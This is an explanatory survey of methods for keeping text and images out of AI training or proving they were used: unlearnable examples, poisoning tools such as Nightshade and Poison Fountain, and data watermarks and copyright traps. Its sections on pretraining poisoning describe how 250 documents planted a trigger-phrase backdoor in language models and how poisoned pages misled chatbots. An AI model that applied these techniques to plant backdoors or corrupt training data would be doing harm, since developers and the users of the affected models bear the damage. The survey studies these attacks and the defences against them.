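If chance accuracy, 10%, is used as the zero-shot score, Huang and colleagues' noise withheld only about 30% of the pretrained network's gain. Transferable Unlearnable Examples, a later method meant to work in more training settings, withheld almost none. As Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones, the protection grew stronger. The image features learned in pretraining had evidently made the network less reliant on the shortcut. Computing the noise on a pretrained surrogate barely improved the protection. For Huang and colleagues' noise, accuracy fell only from 61.8% to 59.8%.

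Their remedy, BAIT, makes the noise strong enough to override the picture. Each class has its own noise. The method searches for noise that solves

$$\min_{\delta}\ L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where }\theta\text{ minimises}\quad L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big)$$

Here x<sup>i</sup> is a picture of class i, and δ<sup>j</sup> is the noise for a different class j. Suppose i is "dog" and j is "cat". The surrogate trains on dog pictures with the dog noise and the label "dog". The search then adjusts the cat noise until the surrogate classifies a dog picture with that noise as "cat". For a network that later trains on the published pictures, the noise predicts the label more reliably than the animal does, even if the network could already recognise dogs.

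BAIT held up well against common countermeasures, except for strong JPEG compression. When Li and colleagues cut out or blended parts of the training pictures, accuracy rose to 21.1% at most. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, raised it only to 27.5% at a quality setting of 20. At a setting of 10, however, accuracy jumped to 68.1%, close to the 74.0% that clean pictures gave at the same setting. Li and colleagues play this down because such strong compression visibly spoils the pictures, but a trainer who wants an accurate classifier has no reason to care how they look.

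Fine-tuning a language model nearly always starts from a pretrained model. Shortcuts in protected text can still harm such a model's performance, as RegText did to Mistral 7B on film reviews. BAIT would be hard to adapt to ordinary prose because it depends on class labels.

### Does a low score mean that nothing was learned?

Tests of protection usually measure accuracy once, at the end of training. In *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues argue that a model may have learned more than this score shows. They trained image classifiers on protected pictures and then searched near the trained weights for better ones. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, small changes to the weights restored much of the accuracy on clean pictures. The methods that looked more resistant on ImageNet had not protected the pictures well to begin with. For example, a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet pictures with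 a one-pixel shortcut scored 56.9% before any search, against 63.4% when trained on clean pictures.

Examples of the task guide the search, so part of the recovered accuracy may come from those examples rather than from the protected data. Running the same search on a model that never trained on the protected data shows how much the examples contribute. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in a study of machine unlearning, which tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model. After most of the unlearning methods they tried, the model recovered more than a model retrained without the data did, so some knowledge had remained in the unlearned model's weights.

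They also tested RegText independently by fine-tuning Mistral 7B on Polarity and examining three of its tasks. For comparison, they retrained the model without the target tasks. This is a better baseline than the zero-shot score because the retrained model had learned the answer format from the remaining tasks. The last column uses the retrained score instead of the zero-shot score.

| Task | Clean text | RegText | Retrained without the target tasks | Gain withheld |
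|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.2 | 78.8 | 69.3 | 52% |
| 2 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 104% |
| 3 | 93.9 | 76.1 | 66.1 | 64% |

In the independent test, RegText blocked all of the model's gain on one task and between half and two-thirds on the other two. In the results of its designers, Java and colleagues, it blocked only 16% of Mistral 7B's gain over the zero-shot score on Polarity. RegText therefore performed better in the independent test than in its designers' own results, although the model still gained about 10 points from the protected text on two of the three tasks.

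Zhang and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to make the RegText-trained model forget these tasks. Accuracy rose instead on the second and third tasks, from 76.1% to between 79.6% and 80.7% on the third, so trying to remove the protected text undid some of the protection. On the first task the model seemed to forget, but modest changes to its weights restored the lost ability. They tested this recovery only on models that had already gone through unlearning, so it shows that the forgetting was shallow but is weaker evidence of how easily a trainer could recover from RegText alone.

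### What do the formal guarantees cover?

Because trainers have so many countermeasures, a mathematical guarantee of protection would be valuable. Two approaches offer one, but both were developed for images, and each guarantees less than its name suggests.

#### Certified learnability

Certified learnability puts an upper limit on the accuracy of models close to one that the data owner has trained. The owner trains a surrogate on the protected data, makes many copies of it, adds random noise of size σ to the weights of each copy, and measures their accuracy on clean data. Suppose the owner wants a limit that holds with probability q for noisy models centred anywhere within a distance η of the surrogate. The limit is then the accuracy that a share

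$$\bar q=\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

of the copies do not exceed, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If q is 0.9 and η is half of σ, the share is Φ(1.28 + 0.5), or about 0.963. So if 96.3% of the copies score 30% or less, a noisy model centred within that distance has at least a 90% chance of scoring 30% or less.

The guarantee applies only to a small region of weights around the owner's surrogate, and a trainer's model may fall outside it. Someone who starts from another model, trains for longer or uses a different architecture will have quite different weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in *SoK* that nobody knows how to steer a model into the certified region without controlling its training. They add that the certified limit may be far below the accuracy a trainer can achieve.

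#### Bayes error

Another approach tries to avoid assumptions about the trainer's model altogether. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, a team that includes the designers of Disclaimer Injection, start from the Bayes error. This is the error rate of the best possible classifier for a given distribution of data:

$$\beta=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\, p(y=c\mid x)\Big]$$

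If a blurred picture has a 70% chance of showing a dog and a 30% chance of showing a wolf, the best answer is "dog", which will be wrong 30% of the time. No amount of training can reduce that error. The team estimates it from the labels of similar pictures, then alters the pictures to raise the estimate. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.057 to 0.245, and a classifier trained on the altered pictures scored 28.1% on clean ones instead of 95.1%.

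They prove that, with small enough steps, the alterations never lower the estimated Bayes error, but they don't show how much it will rise. More importantly, the estimate is for the altered pictures, but the trainer wants to classify clean ones. For example, suppose every class A example lies at −1 on a line and every class B example at +1. The owner moves one in five examples of each class to the other side of zero. The best rule for the altered data is still to answer A on the left and B on the right. This rule gets 20% of the altered examples wrong, so the Bayes error has risen from 0 to 0.2, but the rule still classifies every clean example correctly.

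The method worked with ordinary training because real classifiers don't always find the best rule. With adversarial training, though, accuracy on clean pictures rose from 28.1% to 74.5%, so the theorem, while still true, did not limit what the trainer could achieve.

The method does better than earlier ones when a trainer mixes protected and clean pictures. With half of the training pictures protected, accuracy was 69.7%. When Huang and colleagues' noise was used instead, accuracy was 92.5%, slightly above the 91.2% from training on the clean half alone. As with TextCloak, a trainer who notices the damage can drop the protected half and get back to 91.2%.

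Neither guarantee would transfer easily to prose. The Bayes-error method needs data divided into classes, and it makes small continuous changes that cannot be made to words. Certified learnability could in principle apply to a language model's weights, but a trainer could still choose another model.

### Is it enough to raise the cost?

Defenders of these methods can reply that protection doesn't have to be perfect. Liu and colleagues argue for ExpShield on the grounds that most people who misuse text are careless rather than determined, and a trainer with plenty of other text may skip a page that causes trouble. Several results above fit this reply. A trainer who doesn't clean the data, uses a common model and never checks the scores on clean questions would get little from TextCloak-protected text on some datasets and end up with a damaged model on others.

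The work is unevenly divided between owners and trainers. Each owner has to protect each text, and with TextCloak someone first has to train a rewriter for up to 20 hours. But one programmer can write a filter for invisible characters or repeated warnings, and everyone else, including careless trainers, can then use it for free. The incentive to write such a filter also grows with the number of protected texts, so a method may work best while few people use it.

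Later models are a danger even when the trainer isn't trying to undo the protection. In Radiya-Dixit and colleagues' waiting experiments, the trainer knew nothing about Fawkes and only kept the pictures and switched to another model, as companies do routinely. Making text harder to train on is therefore a reasonable aim if the text loses its value quickly or the owner would have published it anyway. Such protection is a poor reason to publish something private. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues warn that people who trust a protection tool may post pictures they would otherwise have kept to themselves, and those people are worse off than if the tool had never existed.

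## What happens when protected or poisoned text enters pretraining?

Results from fine-tuning are a poor guide to pretraining. TextCloak could spoil a fine-tuning set when only a fifth of the examples were protected, but a fifth of a ten-trillion-word pretraining corpus is two trillion words, more than any owner has. An author with a million words online, roughly ten novels, supplies one word in ten million. Pretraining also lacks the separate questions and answers that the fine-tuning methods rely on.

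### One text among trillions of words

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much bad text it takes to make a model worse in general. They pretrained models that differed only in the share ε of corrupted tokens and compared their perplexity P on clean text. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

$$\Delta(\epsilon)=\frac{P_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon)}{P_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\epsilon^{a}$$

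They prove that a should be 2 if the training objective changes smoothly with the share of bad text and the clean model is at its optimum. A tenth of the bad text would then do a hundredth of the damage. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers, and they changed with the size of the model and the stage of training. Their theory explains how exponents below 2 can arise, which would make small amounts of bad text more harmful than the smooth case predicts. But even if a were only 0.5, reducing the share from one in a hundred to one in ten million would cut the damage about 300-fold. (This is an extrapolation, since they studied larger shares than a single owner could supply.)

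Adding ordinary text on this scale has no visible effect either. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models with 1 or 8 billion parameters, with and without inserted book passages, biographies and test questions. The insertions made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus, about 8,000 times the author's share in the example above, and did not reduce the models' general ability.

One author's work barely changes a model's overall performance, whether or not the work is protected. In pretraining, "unlearnable" can therefore only mean that the model does not retain the content of that work.

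Dilution in a large corpus already provides some of that protection. Wei and colleagues found that memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus, so a model is less likely to memorise a password that appears once in a large corpus than in a small one. Models could also forget text that appeared early in training and never reappeared. Owners control neither the size of the corpus nor the order of training, but a page that appears once among trillions of words is less likely to be memorised than the fine-tuning experiments suggest.

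Other text in the corpus dilutes protected or poisoned text less when the subject is rare. If one local historian has written everything online about a village, the model can learn about that village only from her work, even though it is a tiny share of the corpus.

### From web page to training text

Before pretraining, developers extract plain text from web pages, discard low-quality pages and duplicates, and sometimes have another model rewrite what is left. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) traced what happens to short texts in the comment sections of web pages. They ran archived pages through the processing steps of Dolma 3, an open corpus, and posted nothing to live sites. The table applies their survival rates to 1,000 such comments.

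| Step | Share that passes | Comments left |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting plain text | 71.9% | 719 |
| Rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% | 207 |
| Keeping only English | 40.4% | 84 |
| Quality score | 47.1% | 39 |

About 96% of the inserted comments would never reach training. The filters judge whole pages, so whether a comment passes depends largely on the rest of the page. The pages' original comments did only slightly better, with 7.2% passing the last three steps, compared with 5.5% of the inserted ones. If altering a whole page makes it fail a filter, the owner has succeeded in keeping it out of training, but the alteration has worked as a crude opt-out rather than by making the text hard to learn.

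Extraction can also lose text for reasons unrelated to quality. Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies many corpora, stores a page's code without running its scripts, so it misses any text those scripts would load. For this reason, Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots. An owner could keep an essay out of such an archive, without changing its wording, by having a script load it. But some crawlers do run scripts, and they would still collect the essay.

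Rewriting, which developers use to turn untidy web pages into cleaner prose, is probably the greatest threat to altered text. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. In another test, they inserted exchanges that contained an odd string. The substance of the answers survived in 70% of documents, but the string survived in only 6.7%.

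These were poisoned texts, but a paraphrase would probably drop RegText's stray words and ExpShield's invisible characters as well, since they too are surface additions. The trainer would then have the content without the protection. A paraphrase also removes much of the original wording, so the trainer's paraphrasing might itself help an author who only wants to prevent verbatim copying, but it wouldn't keep an author's facts or arguments out of the model.

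### Copies, quotations and summaries

Protecting the original text does not protect copies that are already online. *Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026), written by an administrator of git.kernel.org, describes an extreme case. The site hosts the source code of Linux. Its main collection records about 1.48 million changes, and the site has about 922 copies of that collection, each with its own web addresses. A crawler that follows every link can download the same change hundreds of times.

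Deduplication reduces such repetition, but it does not necessarily help the owner. A program that looks for exact matches will treat a protected essay and its unprotected copy as different texts and keep both. A program that looks for near matches may keep only the unprotected copy. If a poem is on 20 websites and the poet protects it only on her own site, 19 unprotected copies remain. The most widely copied texts are therefore the hardest to protect. They are also the most likely to be memorised, since Carlini and colleagues found that models reproduce a text verbatim more often when the training data contains more copies of it.

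Reviewers tend to quote a book's best lines, so a model may learn these lines even if it never trains on the book. Similarly, once other outlets have summarized a newspaper's scoop in their own words, the facts are in dozens of texts that the newspaper doesn't control. Protection therefore makes the most sense for work that exists in one place, such as a new essay or a post on a small forum.

### Nightshade: poison as a deterrent

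Owners who can't keep their work out of a corpus might still be able to make it harmful to train on without permission. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for doing this, from the University of Chicago team that made Fawkes and Glaze. Unlike Glaze, which targets fine-tuning on one artist's work, Nightshade is meant to damage the image generator itself, for all its users.

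The attack relies on concept sparsity, meaning that most concepts appear in only a small share of the training data. An image generator may train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but only about 0.1% of the captions mention "dog". In a collection of 600 million pictures, more than 92% of concepts each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000. Someone who wants to spoil one concept has to outweigh only the pictures related to it.

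To make a generator draw cats when a user asks for dogs, Nightshade starts with a real photograph x of a dog and a typical picture x<sup>a</sup> of a cat, which an existing generator has produced. It then looks for a faint change δ that minimises

$$\|F(x+\delta)-F(x^{a})\|_2^2+\alpha\max\big(\|\delta\|_{\text{LPIPS}}-p,\,0\big)$$

Here F turns a picture into the features that a generator learns from. The first term is small when the altered dog has nearly the same features as the cat. LPIPS estimates how different two pictures look to a person. The second term penalises any change above the limit p, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The caption still says "dog", so a person finds nothing wrong, but a generator trained on many such pairs learns to connect the word with the features of cats.

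The team trained Stable Diffusion XL, then a leading open image generator, further on 100,000 new pictures plus the poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned pictures for a concept, an image classifier failed to recognise that concept in 85% of the generated pictures. The failure rate was 76% for the most closely related concepts, such as "puppy" for "dog", and 5% for distant ones, about the same as for a clean model. Poisoning a concept by only giving pictures the wrong captions took 500 to 1,000 examples.

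The figure of 100 poisoned pictures is less surprising when compared with the number of clean pictures of the same concept. If 0.1% of the 100,000 clean pictures had captions mentioning dogs, there were about 100 clean dog pictures, so about half of the new dog pictures were poisoned. When Shan and colleagues trained a model from scratch, the number of poisoned pictures needed grew in proportion to the number of clean ones, at about 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. The larger generators had been pretrained on an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept. If the 2% ratio held at that scale, poisoning one concept from the start would take about 20,000 pictures.

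The team also poisoned many concepts at once, using 100 pictures for each, and the generator began to fail on unrelated requests too. In the table, a higher alignment score means pictures match their descriptions better, and a lower FID means better picture quality. The share of poison is calculated on the assumption that the poisoned pictures were added to the 100,000 clean ones.

| Concepts poisoned | Share of poison in the new pictures | Alignment | FID |
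|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| 100 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| 250 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| 500 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| (Random noise) | | 0.20 | 49.4 |

The image generator was close to producing noise by the end, but by then a third of its new training pictures were poisoned. A small number of poisoned pictures can spoil one concept, but it took a large share of the data to ruin the whole model, much as Halder and colleagues' results for text would suggest.

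The countermeasures Shan and colleagues tried did not help the trainer much. Discarding the pictures with the highest loss caught fewer than half of the poisoned ones and lowered the attack's success by less than 5%. After further training on 200,000 clean pictures, a model poisoned with 500 pictures still failed 84% of the time. Shan and colleagues did not test a cleaning model like BridgePure, which came later and defeated both Glaze and Mist.

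### Can 250 documents poison a language model?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known poisoning experiment on text. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens for the largest. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data and repeated every run three times. They trained 72 models in all.

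The poisoned documents all taught the models to write gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of each model's output, where an increase of 50 meant noticeable nonsense. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was above 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model had trained on over 20 times as much clean text, but this did not weaken the effect.

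This seems to contradict the evidence on dilution. The explanation may partly be that larger models learn more from each example, but the result also held when the researchers gave the two smaller models half or double the usual amount of clean text. A more likely reason is that ordinary text never contains the trigger. More clean text about dogs can counteract a poisoned lesson about dogs, but it doesn't show the model what should follow a phrase that occurs only in the poison. In *Hubble*, by contrast, the model has to retain a passage word for word while learning billions of other passages made of the same common words. No experiment has compared the two kinds of learning directly.

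The study supports a narrower conclusion than its headline number might suggest:

- The models were not worse in general. The aim was a hidden fault, and the models wrote normally when the trigger was absent.
- The researchers put the documents straight into the training data, so the poison did not have to get past a crawler, filters or rewriting. In Graf and colleagues' test, rewriting removed nearly all random strings of this kind.
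- They did not check whether the fault survives the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In a related test, a model had learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and more training on clean text slowly weakened the habit.
- They tested only a few simple behaviours, and more complicated ones might need more documents.

Graf and colleagues found that later training removed most of the effect of poisoned text in their largest model. They pretrained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included repeated claims favouring one company over a rival. When these claims made up 0.001% of the tokens, the largest model chose the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. Training the models as assistants shrank this gap from 11.2 percentage points to 2.3. With a hundred times as much poison, the gap shrank from 19.0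 points to 2.6. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at this higher dose, so later training may remove such preferences more easily from larger models.

A hidden fault is an odd way for a data owner to threaten a trainer. The trainer has good reason to fear a fault that makes the model unsafe, but if users never type the trigger, the model can still use what it learned from the owner's text.

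### Feeding junk to crawlers

Some website operators have stopped waiting for trainers to honour requests and now send junk to the trainers' crawlers. One motive is the load that crawlers put on servers. Ryabitsev reports that git.kernel.org keeps 14 processor cores busy at any time just turning code changes into web pages for scrapers, which is more processing than all legitimate use of the site requires. The scraping is unnecessary, because anyone can download the whole collection with one command.

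Crawler traps, or tarpits, mainly waste a suspected crawler's time by serving it an endless maze of generated pages. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, sends its pages slowly and fills them with text from a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on what followed the previous words in a sample text. Iocaine is a similar tool, and Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for many websites, offers its own maze called AI Labyrinth.

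Poison Fountain is meant to harm the model. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's creators say on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they regard as a threat to humanity. An unnamed source told The Register that members of the project work at major American AI companies. Website operators pass crawler requests on to the service, which returns a new page of text or code each time. The pages look normal but contain errors, such as a sports report that mentions a nonexistent baseball team, the Fort Worth Astros.

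In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report that three people examined 322 Poison Fountain documents and found errors in 68% of them. They also found that the filters of StarCoder2, an open model for code, kept 93.6% of the project's code and 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The filters look at form and don't check whether code is correct. But StarCoder2 trains on files from such sites and not on web pages, so somebody would have to upload the faulty code to one of them before it could enter the training data.

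The researchers then searched Common Crawl for pages from eight public addresses that served junk. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 564 different documents:

| Source | Documents in Common Crawl |
|---|---|
| Nepenthes | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made trap | 55 |
| Poison Fountain | 14 |
| Five other addresses | 0 |

All three sources that got through belonged to the tools' own developers. An independent site that used Poison Fountain did not appear in the archive. The researchers also found one Nepenthes page from early 2025 in FineWeb, a published pretraining corpus. Commercial crawlers may have collected more, but their operators don't publish what they store.

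The 250 documents that were enough for Souly and colleagues all taught one behaviour, so they are a poor comparison for the 564 documents here. Trap pages are random word sequences, and Poison Fountain's errors differ from page to page. Their effect should therefore depend on their share of the corpus, and a few hundred pages among billions is a negligible share. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the junk, and they do not report harm to any model in use.

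The campaigns' visible successes have come through search. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed AI answers stating that President Trump had died of rabies. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, attributes this partly to Reddit users who had been spreading false stories to mislead AI models. By August, one such group had 46,000 followers, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). The blog post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes another case, in which a journalist published a page falsely ranking himself the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters, and leading chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours.

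Despite that post's title, a day is far too short for a company to pretrain and release a new model. The chatbots almost certainly found the page while answering questions. A false page can cause errors in search-based answers when few other pages cover the subject, but it doesn't change the model's weights, and the errors can disappear once the page is removed.

### When would the threat change a trainer's conduct?

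A damaged model can still contain the owner's text. A novelist who adds poisoned documents to her website may cause a fault in a model that can still summarise her novel. Crawler traps and Poison Fountain can keep text out of a model when a site recognises the crawler and sends it junk instead of the real page. The text stays out because the crawler never receives the real page, so an ordinary block would work equally well.

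The argument for poison therefore has to be that it changes what trainers do next. Leaving aside whether it is lawful or fair, this depends on how a trainer weighs the risk. Let V be the value of a site's text to the trainer, q the chance that poison on the site gets through and does harm, and D the cost of that harm. A trainer who considers only money should leave the site out when

$$qD>V$$

For a single blog V is close to zero, so even a small risk could be enough. If the text is worth $10 to the trainer and there is one chance in 50,000 of a fault that costs $1 million to repair, the expected loss is $20, and the trainer should skip the blog. (These figures are invented.)

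Poison can deter trainers from using an author's site only if they know which sites carry the risk. Anonymous poison scattered across the web gives them no reason to respect her wishes, because leaving out her site would not make the corpus any safer. A public warning tells trainers that her site is risky, and it also helps them filter the site out. Shan and colleagues think such filtering would benefit users of Nightshade, because the tool would work as a "do-not-train" filter if trainers learned to detect and discard its pictures.

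They also argue that a trainer who finds poison too late can do little except go back to an older version of the model. This threatens a small company that updates an image generator with a few thousand scraped pictures more than it threatens a large laboratory that keeps many saved versions and filters its data heavily. Owners also have more influence if they jointly control most of the material on a subject, as a film studio may with its characters. The studio can then offer clean copies under licence, which gives the trainer a reason to negotiate. Trainers of general language models have less reason to do so, since they can drop almost any one site without noticing.

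## If a text was used for training, can its owner prove it?

An owner who can't keep a text out of a model may still want to prove that the trainer used it. Few developers list their training data, so the evidence may have to come from the model itself. Membership inference might provide that evidence, but a test that is right more often than not doesn't prove that the text was used. In a dispute, the owner also has to show how often the test would give a positive result when the trainer had never used the text.

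### Why a low loss proves little

A model's low loss on a newspaper article is evidence that it was trained on the article only if its loss would have been higher without that training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that an outsider can't check this for a commercial model, because they would have to retrain it without the article.

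Researchers often test whether a model was trained on an article by comparing the article with texts the model can't have seen, such as articles written after its training ended. But newer articles mention different people and events, so the test may only distinguish older articles from newer ones. An unpublished draft of the same article is a closer match, but other people quote and discuss the published version. A model trained on those quotes and discussions may predict the published version better than the draft, even if it wasn't trained on the article itself.

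Some reported successes of membership inference probably came from such differences. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied two methods that had reached AUCs of 0.86 and 0.88 in earlier tests to CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They had chosen at random which books to include in its training data. The AUCs were 0.513 and 0.524, barely better than guessing. Meeus and colleagues think the model memorised little because it was small and its corpus was large. But the random choice also removed any systematic difference in age or style between the included and excluded books, so such differences may have inflated the earlier scores.

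Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that membership inference tests often flag samples that resemble training data but were not part of it. An accused trainer could demonstrate these false positives in court to discredit the test.

Trainers can also weaken the evidence in advance by paraphrasing the text. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on documents that language models had paraphrased. With adapter training, the average AUC of eight membership tests fell from about 0.68 to 0.58. Models trained on the paraphrases still answered questions about the material slightly better, on average, than those trained on the originals. When the researchers updated all of the model's weights, the AUC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even with paraphrasing.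 However, a score that counts as suspicious for one version of a text may not for another.

### Drawing a mark at random

A data watermark avoids the need to know how an innocent model would behave. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news site that adds a random nine-digit number, such as 456-844-200, to an article. The test then has three steps:

1. Before publication, the owner makes a list of N possible marks, picks one at random and keeps the others secret.
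2. The owner publishes the chosen mark, usually in many documents.
3. When a suspect model appears, the owner measures its loss on all N marks and ranks them from lowest to highest.

If the model never trained on the published mark, then

$$\Pr(\text{rank}\le k)\le \frac{k}{N}$$

Suppose there are 1,000 candidate marks and the published one has the lowest loss. For a model that wasn't trained on the marked text, the probability of this result is at most 0.1%. If the published mark had ranked 20th, the false-alarm probability would be 2%. The model may well assign lower loss to some kinds of marks, such as those with repeated digits, but this can't affect which mark the owner randomly drew.

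The 1 in 1,000 is a false-positive rate, not the probability that the trainer is innocent. If 1,000 owners each tested a model that had never seen their marks, about one would still find the published mark in first place, so someone who plans to test many models needs a longer list. The owner should also fix the list before publication, perhaps by lodging it with a notary. Otherwise, a dishonest owner could invent the unused marks later and choose ones to which any model would assign a low probability.

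When the published mark beats every candidate, its rank doesn't show by how much. Researchers therefore also report a z-score:

$$z=\frac{\ell-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here ℓ is the loss on the published mark, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the losses on the unused marks. If the unused marks have a mean loss of 6.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the published mark has a loss of 5.0, then z is −5. If the losses follow a normal curve, chance alone would give a z of −2 or lower about 2% of the time, and −5 or lower less than once in a million.

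The coin flips in Banaei and colleagues' experiment served the same purpose. An owner could write two versions of each article, publish one at random, and later check whether a model assigns higher probability to the published versions than to the unpublished ones.

### Random strings and lookalike letters

Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, tested two kinds of mark. One is a string of random characters at the end of each document, which a website could hide from visitors. The other replaces ordinary letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, using a list of 28 substitutions. These look identical in two common fonts, but the model receives different tokens, as with ExpShield's split words. The owner can use the same random choice of substitutions throughout or choose separately for each word. Choosing separately gives far more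 possible marks and made the test stronger.

They trained small models on 100 million tokens to see what makes a mark detectable:

- Marking more documents lowers the loss on the mark, but there was little to gain beyond about 200 documents.
- A longer mark gives a more precise test. The loss is an average over the mark's tokens, so the unused marks differ less from one another when each has more tokens.
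- Random strings from different owners hardly interfere, but lookalike letters do. If many owners use them, the model learns most of the possible spellings of a word, including those on the unused lists.

Next, they marked 256 documents and varied the sizes of the model and its training corpus. In a model with 70 million parameters, the mark became harder to detect as the corpus grew to 12 billion tokens, but in one with 410 million, the loss on the mark hardly changed.

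Wei and colleagues tested a much larger open model, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM-176B, using marks that had entered its 341-billion-token training corpus by accident. The marks were hashes in posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A hash is a string that a program computes from a file to identify it. It looks random, so it can stand in for a mark that an owner chose at random.

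By one estimate, a hash is reliably detectable, with a z-score below −2, once it has occurred at least 90 times. Longer hashes needed fewer occurrences: one with 128 characters reached a z-score of about −10 after only 12, while those with 32 characters were strongly detectable only after more than 100. Two long hashes scored poorly despite many occurrences, because most of these were in the same document. An owner should therefore spread a hash over many documents.

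The figure of 90 comes from at most 150 hashes that happened to be in the data, not from a controlled experiment. The corpus was also small by current standards. A mark would have to appear about 2,600 times in 10 trillion tokens to be equally frequent, although a larger model might need fewer copies.

### Copyright traps

Mapmakers have long added fake streets to their maps to detect copying. Meeus and colleagues adapted the idea to language models. They had Llama 2 7B write strange passages, put each passage into a different book between 1 and 1,000 times, and included the books in CroissantLLM's three trillion training tokens. The table shows how well the best test distinguished these passages from similar ones that the researchers had left out.

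| Length of trap | AUC, 10 copies | AUC, 100 copies | AUC, 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The best result is an AUC of 0.748, which is well above chance but too low for a single trap to prove much. It required 100,000 tokens of trap text per book, slightly more than the length of the average book in the collection. That is impractical in a printed novel, but a publisher could spread copies of the trap over thousands of web pages and hide them from readers. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a web crawler collected a trap from an invisible part of a page.

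BLOOM needed far fewer copies, probably because it has about 135 times as many parameters as CroissantLLM and trained on about a ninth as much text. Among the longest and most repeated traps, those with surprising wording were easier to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8 compared with about 0.65 for predictable wording.

#### Exact and near copies

The repetition that makes a trap detectable also makes it easy to remove. Developers have good reason to remove repeated passages, since earlier research found that removing exact repeats cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold, according to *Merlin* (2026). Common filters look for repeated passages of at least 50 tokens, so they would catch a 100-token trap.

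In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tried to avoid this by making each copy slightly different. They put ten copies of a 100-token trap into each of 100 books and fine-tuned CroissantLLM on them. With identical copies, the AUC was 0.90. It was 0.87 with four tokens replaced in each copy, and still 0.68 with 32 replaced. A single copy gave 0.59, so the model had evidently combined what the different versions had in common.

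The position of the changes also affects whether a filter catches the copies. When the researchers replaced four tokens at random positions, the longest run of text that two copies shared averaged 61 tokens, which a 50-token filter would catch. Spacing the replacements evenly cut this average to 41 tokens and barely affected the AUC.

According to Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), copies with 10% of their text changed still had 60% to 80% of the effect of exact copies. This helps owners who set traps but is a problem for anyone who relies on deduplication to prevent memorisation. In The Pile, a widely used training corpus, almost 30% of the repeated passages that Shilov and colleagues sampled also had at least one near copy with no more than four tokens changed. A later version of their research appeared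 in *Nature Communications* in January 2026.

### Invented facts

A trap is still a strange passage even if its wording varies slightly. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) instead uses ordinary prose about something that doesn't exist. The main example is Heritage Pie, a dessert from Argentina with pheasant, okra and papaya. A program draws each of these details at random from a list of plausible ones, and a language model writes many different documents about the pie. The owner later compares the suspect model's loss on the published details with its loss on other combinations, such as a pie from France with turkey.

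These documents got past three kinds of filter in the researchers' tests. One removed long exact repeats, another removed near-identical documents, and the third flagged word sequences that were both unusually frequent and unusually surprising. The third filter caught random strings and repeated passages, but catching the pie documents too would have meant discarding much of the ordinary text.

The facts also survived some later training. Cui and colleagues took OLMo-7B, an open model already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, and trained it on another 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4 after this training and −4.6 after they trained the model further to answer trivia questions.

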